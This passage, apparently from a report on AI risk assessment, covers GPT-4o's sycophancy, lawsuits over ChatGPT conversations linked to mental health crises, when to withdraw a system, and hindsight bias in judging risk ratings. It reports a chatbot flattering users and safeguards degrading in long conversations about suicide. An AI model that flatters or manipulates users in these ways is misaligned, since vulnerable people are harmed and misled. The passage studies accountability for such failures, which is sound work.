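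Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of the dead was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. He began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died in April, so the update of 25 April cannot explain most of those conversations. OpenAI already tested answers about suicide, but acknowledged after the lawsuit that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. This would be a failure of an existing safeguard, and a new test for sycophancy would not fix it. OpenAI has since built a test from difficult long conversations and estimates that its models respond reliably in more than 95% of them.

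Seven more lawsuits in November 2025 alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o prematurely despite internal warnings about sycophancy (Fortune, 2025). In June 2026 Florida sued, alleging that the company had concealed serious risks (Fortune, 2026). Eight more states sued in October. The states present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its protections for younger users (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). These are allegations, but the cases could make public internal records of what staff knew before each release, which OpenAI's own accounts only partly describe.

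### When to withdraw a system

A revision usually ends with a new safeguard, but sometimes the organisation should withdraw the system. The case for withdrawal is clearest when the benefits no longer outweigh the remaining harm, or when another method would do the same job with less harm. Withdrawal is also reasonable if the team can't explain a severe harm or can't measure whether its remedy works, because keeping the system in use would expose people to that harm while the team tests its guesses.

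An organisation should decide before launch what conditions would make it withdraw a system, because people find reasons to keep a system once they depend on it. The invented city's limit of two evictions a year would be one such condition. The final draft of the new ISO guidance (SIST, 2026) similarly recommends that developers fix a model's acceptance criteria at the start, because the test results could otherwise influence the criteria.

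The city also has to decide what to withdraw. Going back to the clerks would lead to more wrongful checks overall, but far fewer on people with irregular earnings. The rule that stops payment causes most of the harm in this example, so the city should withdraw that rule first, even if it keeps the tool.

Withdrawing an AI system can also cause harm. If the invented city switched off the tool, applicants already under investigation would still be without money until an official restarted their payments. NIST's framework calls for procedures to phase out AI systems safely.

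GPT-4o shows how difficult this can be when users are attached to a system. OpenAI removed it when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, then restored it after some paying users asked for more time and said they preferred its warmth. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its stated reasons were that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not mention harm. According to The Decoder, Altman had earlier acknowledged that some users loved the model and that it was harming others. More than 20,000 people signed petitions about the retirement.

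Those petitions are evidence that withdrawal would hurt some people, but weak evidence that the model was safe. If the harm is emotional reliance, the people who rely on the model most will probably object most strongly to losing it. An organisation in this position could still withdraw the model while giving longer notice and offering support.

### Judging the first assessment fairly

A harm looks more predictable after it has happened, so people may blame a team whose assessment was reasonable, or add a safeguard against that harm and neglect more likely harms.

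A harm that a team rated as unlikely can occur even if the rating was correct. Suppose the invented city's register has 40 scenarios, each with a 5% chance of occurring in a given year. If all the ratings are right and the scenarios are independent, two will occur in an average year, and the chance of at least one is 87%. The city should therefore judge its ratings as a group. If six of the 40 occur every year, the ratings are too low.

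A review that examines only harms that occurred can find ratings that were too low but not ratings that were too high, so reviewers should also look at a sample of the other entries. They could also give the original file to people outside the team, without revealing the outcome, and ask which risks need more work. If few of them pick out the harm that occurred, the first team's mistake was probably understandable. This test requires people who haven't heard about the case, and they may be impossible to find after a well-known failure.

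Records from before the harm are the best protection against hindsight. In the invented city, a dated entry records the adviser's objection to the payslip assumption, so nobody has to rely on memory to show that the city was warned. OpenAI's critics have evidence of this kind too. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at the company, told the New York Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She said this after the harm had occurred, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a 2020 debate, in memos and on Slack, about emotional manipulation by AI companions. They add that a researcher identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021 and that Anthropic, a competitor, developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

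This evidence supports the criticism that OpenAI should have had a test for sycophancy by April 2025. It is less clear that the company should have known from its testers' impressions that this update was dangerous. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how often testers had said an update felt off and how many of those updates turned out harmless.
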